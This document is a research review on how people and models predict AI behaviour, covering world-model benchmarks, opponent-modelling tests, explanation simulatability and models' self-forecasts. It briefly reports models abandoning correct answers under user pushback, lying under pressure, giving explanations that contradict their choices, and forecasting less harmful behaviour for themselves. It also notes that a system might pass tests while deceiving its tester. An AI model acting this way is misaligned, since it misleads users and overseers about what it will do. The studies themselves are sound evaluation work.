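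Warrier and colleagues also tested a program that had the exact rules of every world, and it scored below the human benchmark on all three types of task. In planning, it searched for a route to the goal up to ten moves ahead. In change detection, it made random moves in the old and new versions and reported the first difference. These methods are crude, so a better planner might score higher with the same rules. Still, the results show that someone can know the rules exactly and fail a control test, because they also have to work out how to use them.

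The language models did much worse. Warrier and colleagues tested three in October 2025, with one attempt per problem, and later added others, including Claude Opus 4.6 from early 2026.

| | Masked frame | Planning | Change detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 16.7% | 39.9% | not scored |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.6% | 20.9% | 11.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2% | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| o3 | 27.9% | 32.6% | 22.2% |
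| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.2% | 55.8% | 19.8% |

The three models from 2025 did worse at planning than random play, although the random player had up to 1,000 steps and the models may have stopped sooner. Their overall scores ranged from 19.4% to 27.5%, and Opus 4.6 reached 39.9%. The comparison favors people, because each model's single attempt is compared with one of the better of 20 human attempts. Several stronger models have come out since, so the gap between people and models may now be much smaller.

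### Starting over and doing nothing

People explored differently from the models, mainly in how they used resets and idle steps. Resets and idle steps each made up about an eighth of people's actions, counting clicks on different cells as different actions. No model used the two as much. After a reset, people often repeated much of what they had just done. Warrier and colleagues measured this by finding the longest series of actions that occurred in the same order before and after each reset. On a scale where 1 is exact repetition, people averaged 0.64 and the models between 0.19 and 0.36.

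Warrier and colleagues interpret this as deliberate experimentation, in which people repeat a sequence with one thing changed. That is plausible, but the measure may overstate the difference. The display inserted an idle step whenever a person paused briefly, while the models had no time limit on each move. Two stretches of mostly idle steps will look alike whatever the person intended.

While exploring, people also triggered more of the conditional rules in a world's program, 92.5% on average compared with 69% to 83% for the models. For four of the five models analysed, triggering more rules was reliably correlated with higher scores (0.31 to 0.40). Among people the correlation was 0.02, probably because nearly everyone had triggered nearly all the rules. If so, the differences between people's scores came from how they interpreted what they saw.

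The table in Warrier and colleagues' paper contradicts their claim that people clicked on more different cells than every model in every world. In one puzzle world, people clicked on about 76 different cells, while no model clicked on more than 24. In another, people clicked on one cell on average, while every model clicked on at least two. These figures fit better with their other observation, that people concentrate on the actions that change something.

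In one of the worlds, Claude 4 Sonnet pressed the right arrow and saw a blue cell move left, so it concluded in its notes that the keys worked in reverse. Then the up and down arrows also seemed to move the cell left, and near the edge every key seemed to make it bounce back and forth. Claude noted no idle steps while exploring, but in the test recording the cell kept moving when nobody pressed anything. A few idle steps would have shown that the cell moves by itself and that the keys may do nothing. Ana would make the same mistake if her bot always turned curt after ten messages and she looked for the message that caused it.

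### Experimenting on another player

Unlike a grid world, Ana's partner has a strategy, or policy, for responding to her. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) studied how to uncover such a policy by experiment. Its learners were language models, so the results don't show how well people would do, but the models' records include good examples of strong and weak experiments.

The hidden partners are 75 programs, each between 29 and 443 lines long. They play five games, including poker and BattleSnake, in which competing snakes look for food on a grid. The learner gets five rounds to write a program that plays like the hidden one. In each round, it watches the hidden program play 20 games against various opponents. It can also write up to five opponents of its own, called *probes*, and study how the hidden program plays against them. Like Ana, the learner can lead its partner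 into a chosen state only through its own moves.

Rahmani and colleagues score the copy on new games by comparing its move with the hidden program's move in each situation. The distance between two moves runs from 0 to 1, so that betting 90 chips where the hidden program bets 100 counts as a near miss and folding as a bad one. The final score is

Δ = 1 − D_min / D₀

where D₀ is the average distance for the simple program that every learner starts with, and D_min is the lowest average distance the learner reaches in any round. GPT-5 did best of the twelve models tested, closing 72% of the initial distance, and the weakest model closed 34%. This is a demanding prediction test. It also resembles an explanation test, since the copy states a complete rule, but a program can make the same moves for different reasons.

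GPT-5 used a good sequence of experiments to study one BattleSnake program. It first compared the program's moves with a simple rule, which was to head for the nearest food. In one position the snake should have moved left under this rule, but it went up. GPT-5 checked the whole board, then looked for a position in which a vertical and a horizontal move would both bring the snake closer to food. It concluded that the program rules out unsafe moves, then heads for the nearest food, and prefers vertical moves to break ties. It planned to test this rule on the next batch of games. For Ana, a short message about her childhood would similarly separate the effect of topic from that of length.

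The stronger models also designed better probes. GPT-5 wrote an opponent that avoided walls and occupied cells, so that games would last longer and put the hidden program in more varied situations. GPT-5.4-mini often submitted an opponent that never moved. That is useful once, as a baseline, but it reveals little about how the program responds to other players, just as answering "ok" to every message in a chat would reveal little about an AI.

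Even so, the models did most of their learning by watching. Rahmani and colleagues tested four models in five games, with and without probes. Probes helped in 16 of the 20 combinations, but the average gains were small. With probes, GPT-5's distance from the hidden programs fell from 0.16 to 0.15 and DeepSeek v4 Pro's from 0.26 to 0.20, while two weaker models gained almost nothing on average. Most models had only one run per target, and repeated runs in three of the games gave quite different results, so small differences are weak evidence. Still, that the models could learn by watching alone fits Geddes's finding that observers who looked for Clegg's rule could learn it from a recording.

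The learners often made a good copy worse by revising it. When GPT-5 changed one BattleSnake copy to prioritize vertical moves more strictly, the copy matched the hidden program less closely. Depending on the model, the final copy was worse than an earlier version for 16% to 55% of targets. GPT-5 could see the drop because it could score every version on new games. Ana gets no such score, so she would have to write down her predictions and count the misses to learn that her new theory was worse than her old one.

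Rahmani and colleagues also tested whether the copies helped with control. Five models wrote programs to beat 20 of the hidden players, given either the game's rules alone, the recovered copy, or the hidden player's actual code. Every model won more often with the copy than with the rules alone, and most often with the actual code. Models that did badly with the rules alone gained the most. In these games, being able to predict an opponent, even imperfectly, made it easier to beat, unlike in the educational game Jiang and Wang describe.

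### What would change in a conversation

The hidden players in RevengeBench never adapt to being studied, which makes experiments on them easy to interpret. In a chat, each of Ana's experiments becomes part of the conversation and so alters the bot she is testing. She could reset the bot by starting a new chat, provided it keeps no memory between chats. But she couldn't rely on repeating a sequence with one change, as people did in the grid worlds, because the bot may answer the same messages differently the second time. She also has no idle step, since most chatbots do nothing until someone writes. She could send a bland message instead, but the bot may react to its blandness.

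People do experiment on chatbots without being asked to. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), 11 of 22 participants systematically tested a chatbot called Day. One checked whether it would remember things. Another made up a story with Spider-Man as a Confederate president, then returned to ordinary conversation in later sessions to see whether Day would question it. A third tried to get it to make a mistake about the current year. These tests checked what Day could do but didn't isolate what caused its responses, and nobody scored what the participants learned from them.

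Two of the AutumnBench tasks would also need new scoring. A masked-frame problem has one correct option, but a chatbot could give many replies to the same message, so an experimenter would have to ask about a feature of the reply, such as whether it is warm. Change detection depends on outcomes that the old rules could not have produced, and almost no reply is impossible for a language model. Ana would have to notice that curt replies had become more common, which would take many replies.

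AutumnBench's results are hard to apply to chatbots mainly because the rules differ in size and kind. The program for the treasure world is about two dozen lines long, and a click on a given cell does the same thing whatever the player means by it. The effect of a message to a chatbot depends on what its words mean in context, so Ana has no short list of features to vary one at a time. AutumnBench's designers also wanted worlds that people would find intuitive. Of the 43 worlds, 15 imitate physical processes such as floating or plant growth, and 14 resemble board games or puzzles. Players could start from good guesses about how such things behave, whereas Ana's guesses about a chatbot may be less useful.

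## Are machines harder to predict than people?

Ana's guesses about a new chatbot come largely from dealing with people, but a machine may be harder to predict. *Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023) compared how well people predict a machine and a human who are equally good at lunar lander, a video game in which the player fires a spaceship's engines to land it between two flags before time runs out.

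### Forecasting a landing

The 119 participants, students at universities in Zurich, first played 30 rounds and landed safely about one time in ten. They then watched recordings of 20 landing attempts by a human pilot and 20 by an AI pilot, a small neural network that had learned the game by trial and error. Each recording stopped between halfway and three-quarters of the way through, and the student predicted whether the landing would succeed. Students could earn money for correct predictions but weren't told during the test which ones were correct. Kandul and colleagues made sure that both pilots succeeded in 60% of the recordings, so neither was easier to predict simply because it rarely failed.

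Some students saw on the screen who was flying, and the others did not. The table gives the share of landings they predicted correctly.

| | AI pilot, successes | AI pilot, failures | Human pilot, successes | Human pilot, failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who knew who was flying | 61.6% | 54.2% | 69.8% | 65.9% |
| Students who did not know | 58.6% | 57.5% | 65.6% | 66.2% |

Overall, students were right about 58% or 59% of the time for the AI pilot and 66% to 68% for the human. Always predicting "success" would have been right 60% of the time, slightly better than the students did on the AI pilot. The students had still learned something from the AI's flights, since those who knew who was flying predicted success for 62% of the AI landings that succeeded and 46% of those that failed, a difference of 16 points. For the human pilot, the difference was 36 points.

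Kandul and colleagues attribute the gap to flying style. People usually steadied the ship above the landing pad and then came down. The AI pilot tended to drift outside the flags, then slide along the ground to the middle. A student who had just spent 30 rounds trying to stay between the flags would probably have taken that drift as a sign of trouble. Knowing that a machine was flying made no reliable difference to how hard students found it to predict, which fits this explanation.

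The students did not notice the gap. When Kandul and colleagues asked them how many predictions they had got right, the students estimated about the same number for both pilots. Students who were better at landing the ship also thought they had predicted better, by about two percentage points for every ten points of landing success, but they had not.

The study compares one AI pilot with one human operator, and a human with an odd flying style might have been just as hard to predict. The students also only watched and got no feedback, so they had little chance to learn what the AI pilot's drift usually led to. The result is outdated as evidence about AI systems, because a small network trained only to land a spaceship has little in common with a model trained on human writing.

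### What people learn about a stranger in ten minutes

Ana's situation is closer to meeting a stranger than to the human pilot, though the pilot is still a useful benchmark. In *Asking the right questions?*, Brockbank, Dee and colleagues (2026) paired people online for a ten-minute text chat. Before the chat, each person completed a 44-item personality questionnaire, rating from 0 to 100 how well statements such as "is talkative" described them. Afterwards, they predicted their partner's ratings.

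Brockbank and colleagues simply told 76 pairs of people to get to know each other. Another 203 pairs took turns choosing questions from a list. Some got deep questions, such as what their past self would think of them now, and the rest got small talk, such as describing their last trip to the zoo. As a baseline, a separate group of 50 people met nobody and predicted how a typical person would answer.

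Error here is the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and actual ratings. The typical error was large in all three groups, at 31.8 points after free chat, 32.4 after small talk and 32.7 after deep questions. The probability that people predicted better than the typical-person guess was 98% for free chat, 67% for small talk and 31% for deep questions. So free chat helped a little, while people who discussed deep questions probably did no better than if they had never met their partner. But the three groups did not differ reliably, and free chat was a separate study, so the results don't show that it works better than a list of questions.

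The choice of question hardly mattered either. Brockbank and colleagues suggest that people may not open up to a stranger in ten minutes, however probing the question, or that deep questions reveal things a personality questionnaire doesn't measure.

The overall figures also combine effects that went in opposite directions. The average error across the three groups was about seven points below the baseline for agreeableness but 13 points above it for neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious or low. People would therefore have predicted neuroticism better by ignoring the conversation and guessing the average. They thought their partners were calmer and more outgoing than the partners had said they were, perhaps because the partners were trying to make a good impression.

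As in the loan-risk experiment, confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, and how well people felt they had got to know their partner was not reliably related to how accurately they predicted. They predicted more accurately when the partner had sent more messages, though talkative people may just be easier to predict.

The questionnaire is about how a stranger describes himself, whereas Ana's test is about predicting what her partner will say next. Someone could be good at one and bad at the other, but the comparison with a typical person applies to both.

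### A good score without knowing the partner

People can predict a partner correctly either because they know something about that partner or because they assume something that happens to be true of partners in general. An ordinary accuracy score doesn't distinguish between these.

Suppose that on each yes-or-no item in a questionnaire, 80% of people give the same answer. Someone who always predicts the more common answer will be right about a stranger 80% of the time. If she instead predicts that the stranger will answer as she does, she will be right when both give the more common answer or both give the other, which happens on average 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time.

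If the stranger is instead a machine that gives the usual human answer to only three of the ten items, predicting the usual answer is right 30% of the time. Predicting one's own answer is right 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 38% of the time.

| Way of predicting | Human partner | Machine partner |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Assume the partner answers as oneself | 68% | 38% |
| Assume the partner answers as most people do | 80% | 30% |

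None of these methods uses any information about the partner, yet two of them make the human look far more predictable than the machine. If someone talks to the human for ten minutes and then scores 82%, she beats the coin by 32 points but the average-person guess by only two. The two-point gain is the better measure of what she learned in the conversation.

### Expecting a machine to choose as people do

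*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) measured these assumptions using GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. In January 2025, 300 people in the United States made nine choices about money, such as how much to bet or give away. They then predicted GPT-4o's average choice when it was instructed to choose for a human user. They read the instructions but never talked with the model, so they had only their prior knowledge to go on. In September, another 300 people made the same choices and instead predicted the average choice of the other participants.

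| | First group's own choice | Their prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's choice | Second group's own choice | Their prediction for other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 | 20 | 24 |
| Tokens bet on a 35% chance of tripling them, out of 100 | 32 | 36 | 12 | 31 | 33 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% | 55% | 56% |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In the three prisoner's dilemma problems, people's average predictions missed the average human choice by less than four points and GPT-4o's average choice by 17 to 41 points.

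He and colleagues distinguish two mistakes. *Anthropomorphic projection* is expecting the AI to choose as people in general do, and *self-projection* is expecting it to choose as one would oneself. In their model, a person's prediction is

ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × b

Here b is the AI's choice minus the average human choice. Someone who makes neither mistake has ρ = 0 and r = 1, and so predicts the AI's choice exactly. In the giving problem, ρ was about 0.35 and r about 0.20. GPT-4o gives 49 tokens and the average person gives 27, so b is 22. A person who would give 40 tokens should predict that GPT-4o gives 0.35 × 40 + 0.65 × 27 + 0.20 × 22, or about 36.

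Across the nine problems, r ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 and ρ from 0.15 to 0.49. Even these low values of r may be too high, because He and colleagues estimate r from distances and ignore direction. In the betting problem, they report an r of 0.15, even though people predicted on average that GPT-4o would bet 36, which is further from its actual bet of 12 than people's own average bet of 32.

People projected their own choices onto other people about as strongly as onto GPT-4o. The ratio between the two effects averaged 0.87, with slightly more projection onto people. The second group still assumed that others were like themselves, but they predicted better because the average person in a group is fairly like the people in it, so the assumption caused less error. He and colleagues are cautious about comparing the two groups' accuracy, because they ran the experiments eight months apart and the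 second group was older.

He and colleagues also had participants predict how GPT-4o would share 200 tokens, a choice the participants had never made themselves, so they could not simply repeat an answer they had just given. People who had been generous in the other sharing problems again expected more generosity from the model. Participants who used AI tools more often were no more accurate than the others and projected their own choices onto the model about as much.

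Newer models may make choices closer to what people expect, which would reduce the first mistake. Self-projection should be more persistent. People with different tastes will predict different answers from a model that gives everyone the same one, so most of them must be wrong. A model tailored to its user would reduce this problem only as far as it had accurate information about the user's tastes. According to He and colleagues' model, people who expect an AI to choose as humans do can end up worse off when its preferences become more human, because they hand over more decisions than the improvement justifies.

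*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) found a similar gap when people judged ability. In a small side test, participants saw an answer to one chemistry or logic question and estimated how likely the same respondent was to get another one right. They knew that some answers came from people and some from AI systems, but not which. When the respondent was human, the more confident participants were, the more often the second answer was right. For language models the relation was much less clear. In one example from the main study, people who saw the model Llama-2 work out which position a soccer player ended up in became more confident that it could solve a nearly identical puzzle, which it then got wrong.

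These judgments make sense when applied to people, who can usually do easy things if they can do hard ones of the same kind. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) found that people judge AI the same way, treating failure at something humans find easy as strong evidence that the system is bad overall. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they aren't. The models in these studies are old, and newer ones may fail less often on easy variants of problems they can solve.

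People make some special assumptions about machines. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), participants played a game in which each player picks a number and the one closest to a set fraction of the average wins. If all players reason perfectly and expect the same of each other, they pick zero. Participants chose zero more often against language models than against humans. Of 11 who chose zero against the models, six mentioned the models' ability to reason and four mentioned cooperation. These assumptions are about language models in general, and someone who holds them may know nothing about the particular model she is playing.

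### When a machine is easy to predict

Complex machines can be predictable. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, showed 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without explaining how the algorithm worked. Participants then saw pairs of new posts and predicted which one the algorithm would rank higher, so random guessing would be right half the time.

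Popowski and colleagues expected people to predict an algorithm successfully only if it met three conditions. Its concept had to be *available*, meaning that people recognise it; *compact*, meaning that it forms a single idea instead of a mixture; and *aligned*, meaning that the person and the algorithm apply it in the same way. Accuracy was highest when an algorithm met all three conditions and close to chance when it failed even one. Some algorithms built on language models were easy to predict, while some that only counted words were not.

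To do well, participants had to learn from the feed which concept the algorithm used, and their own understanding of it had to match the algorithm's. A person can predict how a language model will sort posts into political and non-political without knowing its billions of parameters, because she would sort most of the posts the same way. But a ranking algorithm repeats one task, whereas a chatbot's replies in an open conversation may not follow any single concept. People may therefore predict the chatbot's answers much better for some questions than for others.

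### Human minds are opaque too

Nick Chater and Simon Myers, writing for Warwick Business School, argue that opacity is a familiar problem. A human brain has around 100 billion neurons, and people can't inspect anyone's, including their own. They still predict each other well enough to live together, because they ask for reasons, ask what-if questions and notice when someone contradicts himself. Chater and Myers propose dealing with AI systems in the same way, alongside research into their inner workings. On this view, Ana may be able to understand her bot even though she can't see inside it.

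People may be easier to predict than machines because they share a psychology. They have similar brains, bodies and evolutionary history, so one person can assume that another has roughly familiar goals and that the reasons he gives bear some relation to why he acted. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that people's own mental life is their handiest reference point for interpreting anything else. But a language model's stated reasons may have no reliable connection to the computation that produced its answer.

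Chater and Myers raise this objection themselves and reply that the reasons people give are often unreliable too. People confabulate, meaning they sincerely make up plausible reasons afterwards because they have no access to the real ones. Chater and Myers say human interaction works anyway because people test what they are told.

This reply addresses only the reliability of stated reasons, and a shared psychology also helps people predict each other in other ways. The people in He and colleagues' second group predicted others' choices closely without asking them anything. In Brockbank and colleagues' chats, ten minutes of talking freely or working through probing questions added little to what people could have guessed about anyone. Pairs with similar personalities also predicted each other better, even after a correction for the tendency to guess answers like one's own. Although human minds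 are opaque, much of people's success at predicting each other in a brief meeting seems to come from what they can assume beforehand, and they have to rely more on questioning when those assumptions fail.

Asking a model about itself may not make up the difference. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared what language models said about their own behaviour with how they behaved. Asking about "capable AI agents in general" gave slightly better predictions than asking a model about itself. The average measured behaviour of other models, which required no questions to the model, had a correlation of 0.37 with the model's own behaviour. Using this average is like guessing that someone will behave as a typical person would. A model's account of itself should have to predict its behaviour better than this average before anyone treats the account as knowledge of that model.

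Testing a partner is more reliable than asking for a self-description, because it doesn't depend on the partner's self-knowledge. But Chater and Myers warn that a system could pass every such test and still be unreliable or be deceiving the person testing it.

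## Predicting a language model's next answer, with and without its own explanation

Chater and Myers recommend asking an AI system for its reasons and testing it with what-if questions. In several experiments that combine the two, a person sees a language model answer one question, with or without an explanation, then predicts its answer to a changed version of the question. *Counterfactual simulatability* is how well people can make such predictions.

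In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), a model answers a question x and explains its answer. From the question, answer and explanation, a person forms a mental model, which they use to predict the model's answer to a new question x′. If they can't tell what the model would answer, x′ is *unsimulatable*. A good explanation has *generality*, meaning it lets people predict answers to questions other than x, and *precision*, meaning those predictions are correct.

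*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives an example. A user asks whether dolphins swim, and the model answers yes, explaining that all aquatic animals swim. The user will then expect it to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, its explanation was general but not precise. For open-ended tasks, people can use an explanation to narrow the possible outputs, for instance to summaries that mention a certain event, but not to predict the exact wording. Ana's prediction that a reply will be warm narrows the possibilities in the same way.

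### One answer and one changed question

The January 2026 study *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* tested how well people predict a language model's answers. In one item, GPT-4, presented to participants as a "robot", says that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling lane. The participant has to predict whether it would still say no if the Oscars had the size, shape and weight of standard pins.

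Without an explanation, the participant can assume that the robot will repeat its answer, or that it will switch to yes because the obvious obstacle is gone. Later she also reads the robot's reasoning, which is that pins and Oscars have different purposes, shapes and weights, and that the swap would damage the Oscars and disrupt the game. The change to the question removes the objection about shape and weight but not the one about purpose, so even someone who believes the explanation could defend either answer.

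The instructions stress that participants must guess what the model will answer, even if they think it is wrong. Otherwise the test would measure how much they know about the world. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 follow-up questions correctly. Someone who gives the right answer every time will score 80% without learning anything about the model, and will miss all 20 of its errors. The instruction can't rule this out, since people who have no idea what the model will say may fall back on their own beliefs. The researchers therefore also asked for a short written reason for each guess, which can show whether a participant was thinking about the model or only about the subject of the question.

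### What 28 people predicted

The participants were 28 student volunteers, 18 of whom used language models frequently. They saw items without explanations in the first phase and with explanations in the second. In both phases they had to guess yes or no, so chance was 50%. People who had no idea were to guess anyway and report the lowest confidence.

The researchers took 50 starter questions from a collection of yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. They made seven follow-ups to each. Three came from language models with instructions to write a question whose answer one could confidently guess from the robot's first answer. The other four came from set kinds of edit:

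- reversing a premise, as in the bowling question
- adding one or two background facts
- replacing a key term with a synonym or a broader term
- changing a word such as "all" to "some"

| How the follow-up was made | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Correct by repeating the model's first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | 50% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | 48% |
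| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 48% |
| Premise reversed | 36% | 40% | 47% |
| Background facts added | 76% | 82% | 65% |
| Key term replaced | 76% | 80% | 60% |
| "All", "some" and similar words changed | 82% | 84% | 60% |

The last column is calculated from how often the answer changed across the full set of questions, so it is only a rough guide to the 50 that people saw. By this estimate, someone who always predicted that the first answer would be repeated would be right about 54% of the time. Participants without explanations were right 61.4% of the time overall, which is about 7 percentage points better than that strategy and about 11 points better than random guessing.

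Their accuracy was only two points higher with explanations, and the study reports no significance test for the difference. Each percentage in the table comes from 100 guesses. If all 700 guesses in a phase were independent, random error would typically shift the difference by two or three points. The phase with explanations always came second, so practice may have contributed to both this gain and the much larger rise in confidence.

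People did worse than chance at predicting GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions that reversed a premise. GPT-4 had written these follow-ups so that the correct answer would flip, and the study's guidance suggested that opposite conditions might bring opposite answers. Participants may have expected GPT-4 to change its answer more often than it did.

Participants' written reasons show that an explanation helped when it stated a rule that also covered the follow-up question, because people could apply the rule themselves. It helped little when it didn't mention the condition that had changed. One participant noted that the robot had said a dealer could buy a Boeing 737 "if all conditions align", and couldn't tell what it would say once a condition was different. A convincing detail could also mislead people who had guessed correctly before seeing the explanation. One explanation compared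 mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, which led a participant to conclude that the robot would call police work dangerous.

### Model judges are poor substitutes for people

Researchers often use language models as predictors instead of people. In the same study, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 also predicted the answers, and explanations appeared to help them far more than they helped people. Accuracy rose by about 31 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, and 15 for GPT-4.1.

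These gains aren't comparable with people's two-point gain, because the judges could decline to guess and the researchers counted that as a wrong answer. On one set of follow-ups, GPT-4.1 guessed on 91% of items after reading GPT-4's explanations, up from 74.5%, and its score rose from 62.2% to 80.7%. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined, it would have scored about 75% before and 85% after, so nearly half of its 18.5-point gain came from declining less often.

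The judges' predictions also often differed from people's. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same yes-or-no answer as the participants about 60% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 57%, compared with 50% for random guessing. An explanation that helps one model predict another may therefore not help a person much.

### From one answer to other abilities

People also draw conclusions from a single answer when they have no explanation. Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgments of this kind. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and then revised the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, ranging from law to arithmetic.

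Most randomly chosen pairs of questions left people's estimates unchanged, so Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to find pairs that would change them. It predicted that people revise their estimates 46% of the time after seeing a wrong answer and 32% of the time after seeing a right one. For example, people learn little about a model's ability to answer chemistry questions when it gets an easy question about colour right, but they start to doubt that ability when it gets the colour question wrong.

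Such conclusions matter because people use them to decide which tasks to give a model. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who has seen it do advanced calculus will also trust it with basic calculus and get wrong answers, while a user of the first model will stick to arithmetic.

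Vafa and colleagues measured how well people's expectations fit eight real models by scoring each prediction as

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the person's belief that it will be correct. The weight α sets how much it matters that the person doubts the model when it is wrong. Each value of α corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), so α = 1 means a threshold of 50% and α = 99 means a threshold of 99%.

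At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models, at 0.569 after rescaling to a maximum of 1. At 99% it scored lowest, at 0.379, while the much weaker Alpaca 7B scored highest, at 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that people become overconfident about the most capable models when errors have serious consequences. The evidence for this reversal is weak, because the scores at the 99% threshold differ by little more than 0.01, and Vafa and colleagues estimated people's beliefs with their small language model instead of asking people about each pair.

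Dreyfuss and Raux found that people similarly generalise from failures on easy tasks. But nobody seems to have repeated the high-stakes comparison with newer models, and Vafa and colleagues note that people's expectations may change as they become more familiar with these systems.

### Which explanations carry information

GPT-4's explanations may have helped people so little because they contained little useful information, or because people could not use the information they contained. Studies that use models as judges can test at least the first possibility.

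In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) followed up their study of the 28 volunteers by comparing kinds of explanation. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages, across 1,204 pairs. The table shows the rise in exactly correct predictions.

| What GPT-5 mini also saw | Gain in percentage points |
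|---|---|
| An explanation written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| The sentence in the passage that most influenced the answer | 10 to 17 |
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18 to 24 |

Much of the benefit of a model's step-by-step reasoning carried over to predicting other models' answers. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of Llama 3's own answers by 24 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by 18 on average. In one case the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, which helps predict how any careful reader would answer a question about the Eastern office.

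Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 more recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer about a similar case that differed in at most two features. Mayne and colleagues measured the gain as a share of the largest improvement possible:

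gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30%. The gain ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. Explanations from current models therefore do contain information about how those models will answer nearby questions. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable. Qwen3-32B answered inconsistently enough that even a predictor who knew its most likely answer to every question would have gained only 78%, compared with 36% for predictors who saw its explanations.

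Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by two to four percentage points, so the other model's explanations were about nine-tenths as useful. The difference was consistent across five families of models, which is some evidence that models have knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But most of the benefit came from having any sensible explanation of the answer.

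Explanations were sometimes badly misleading. For 6% to 15% of predictions, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to drive a car straight on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its explanation was that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, though anyone who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would drive straight on.

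No people took part in either study, so neither shows whether a person could extract the same information. The volunteers' results give little reason for optimism, though GPT-4 is an old model and its explanations may have been less informative than its successors'.

### Asking a model how it would behave

If Ana asks her bot in which situations it turns curt, she is asking it to forecast its own behaviour, which is harder than giving a reason for one answer. *Strangers to Themselves* tested such forecasts from 12 models on nine sets of behavioural tests, including tests of lying under pressure and giving in to the user.

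One test measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, separately for each exam subject. The researchers asked the model to predict its rate for every subject, then calculated the correlation between the predicted and actual rates. A correlation of 1 means the predictions track the differences between subjects perfectly, and 0 means they don't track them at all. A model that abandons correct answers more often in law than in chemistry can score well by predicting that difference, even if both predicted rates are too low. Llama 3.3 70B predicted a rate of zero for every subject, so its predictions don't help a user identify the subjects where it does abandon correct answers.

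The researchers also asked each model how "capable AI agents in general" would behave, and checked how well other models' answers about themselves predicted that model's behavior. They did all this twice, first with only a description of the situation and then with the exact test questions.

| Whose behaviour the question was about | Correlation, description only | Correlation, exact test questions |
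|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Capable AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Other models, each describing itself (average) | 0.10 | 0.35 |

With the exact questions, the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 was not statistically significant, so asking about AI agents in general worked about as well as asking about the model itself. The figure of 0.35 benefits from averaging several models' answers, which removes some of their random error. But even when the researchers compared answers one model at a time, a model's answers had a correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. When models describe themselves, they seem to be mostly describing AI assistants in general.

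Actual behaviour was a better guide. Across all the tests, other models' average measured behaviour had a correlation of 0.53 with a model's own. The 0.37 mentioned earlier was for Llama 3.3 70B in the test of giving way. When the researchers gave models a record of their own past behaviour, the correlation for self-prediction rose to 0.19, but Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 by reading the same records as an outsider. Ana would probably learn more from rereading her transcript than from asking the bot to describe itself.

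Models consistently predicted less harmful behaviour when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. On tests of such behaviour, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves. Even a confident assurance from a bot that it would never do something is therefore weak evidence.

These results are compatible with the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for self-explanations. In their study, models explained an answer they had just given, and the predictors applied that explanation to a nearly identical case. In *Strangers to Themselves*, models forecast how often they would do something across many situations. Ana might learn something useful by asking the bot about one reply and then trying a slightly different message, but learn little by asking about its character in general.

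### Catching wrong answers

People who rely on an AI system's answers most need to predict when those answers will be wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an explanation or a probability helps them do this. Participants had to solve problems, so if they doubted the AI's answer, they also had to find the right one themselves.

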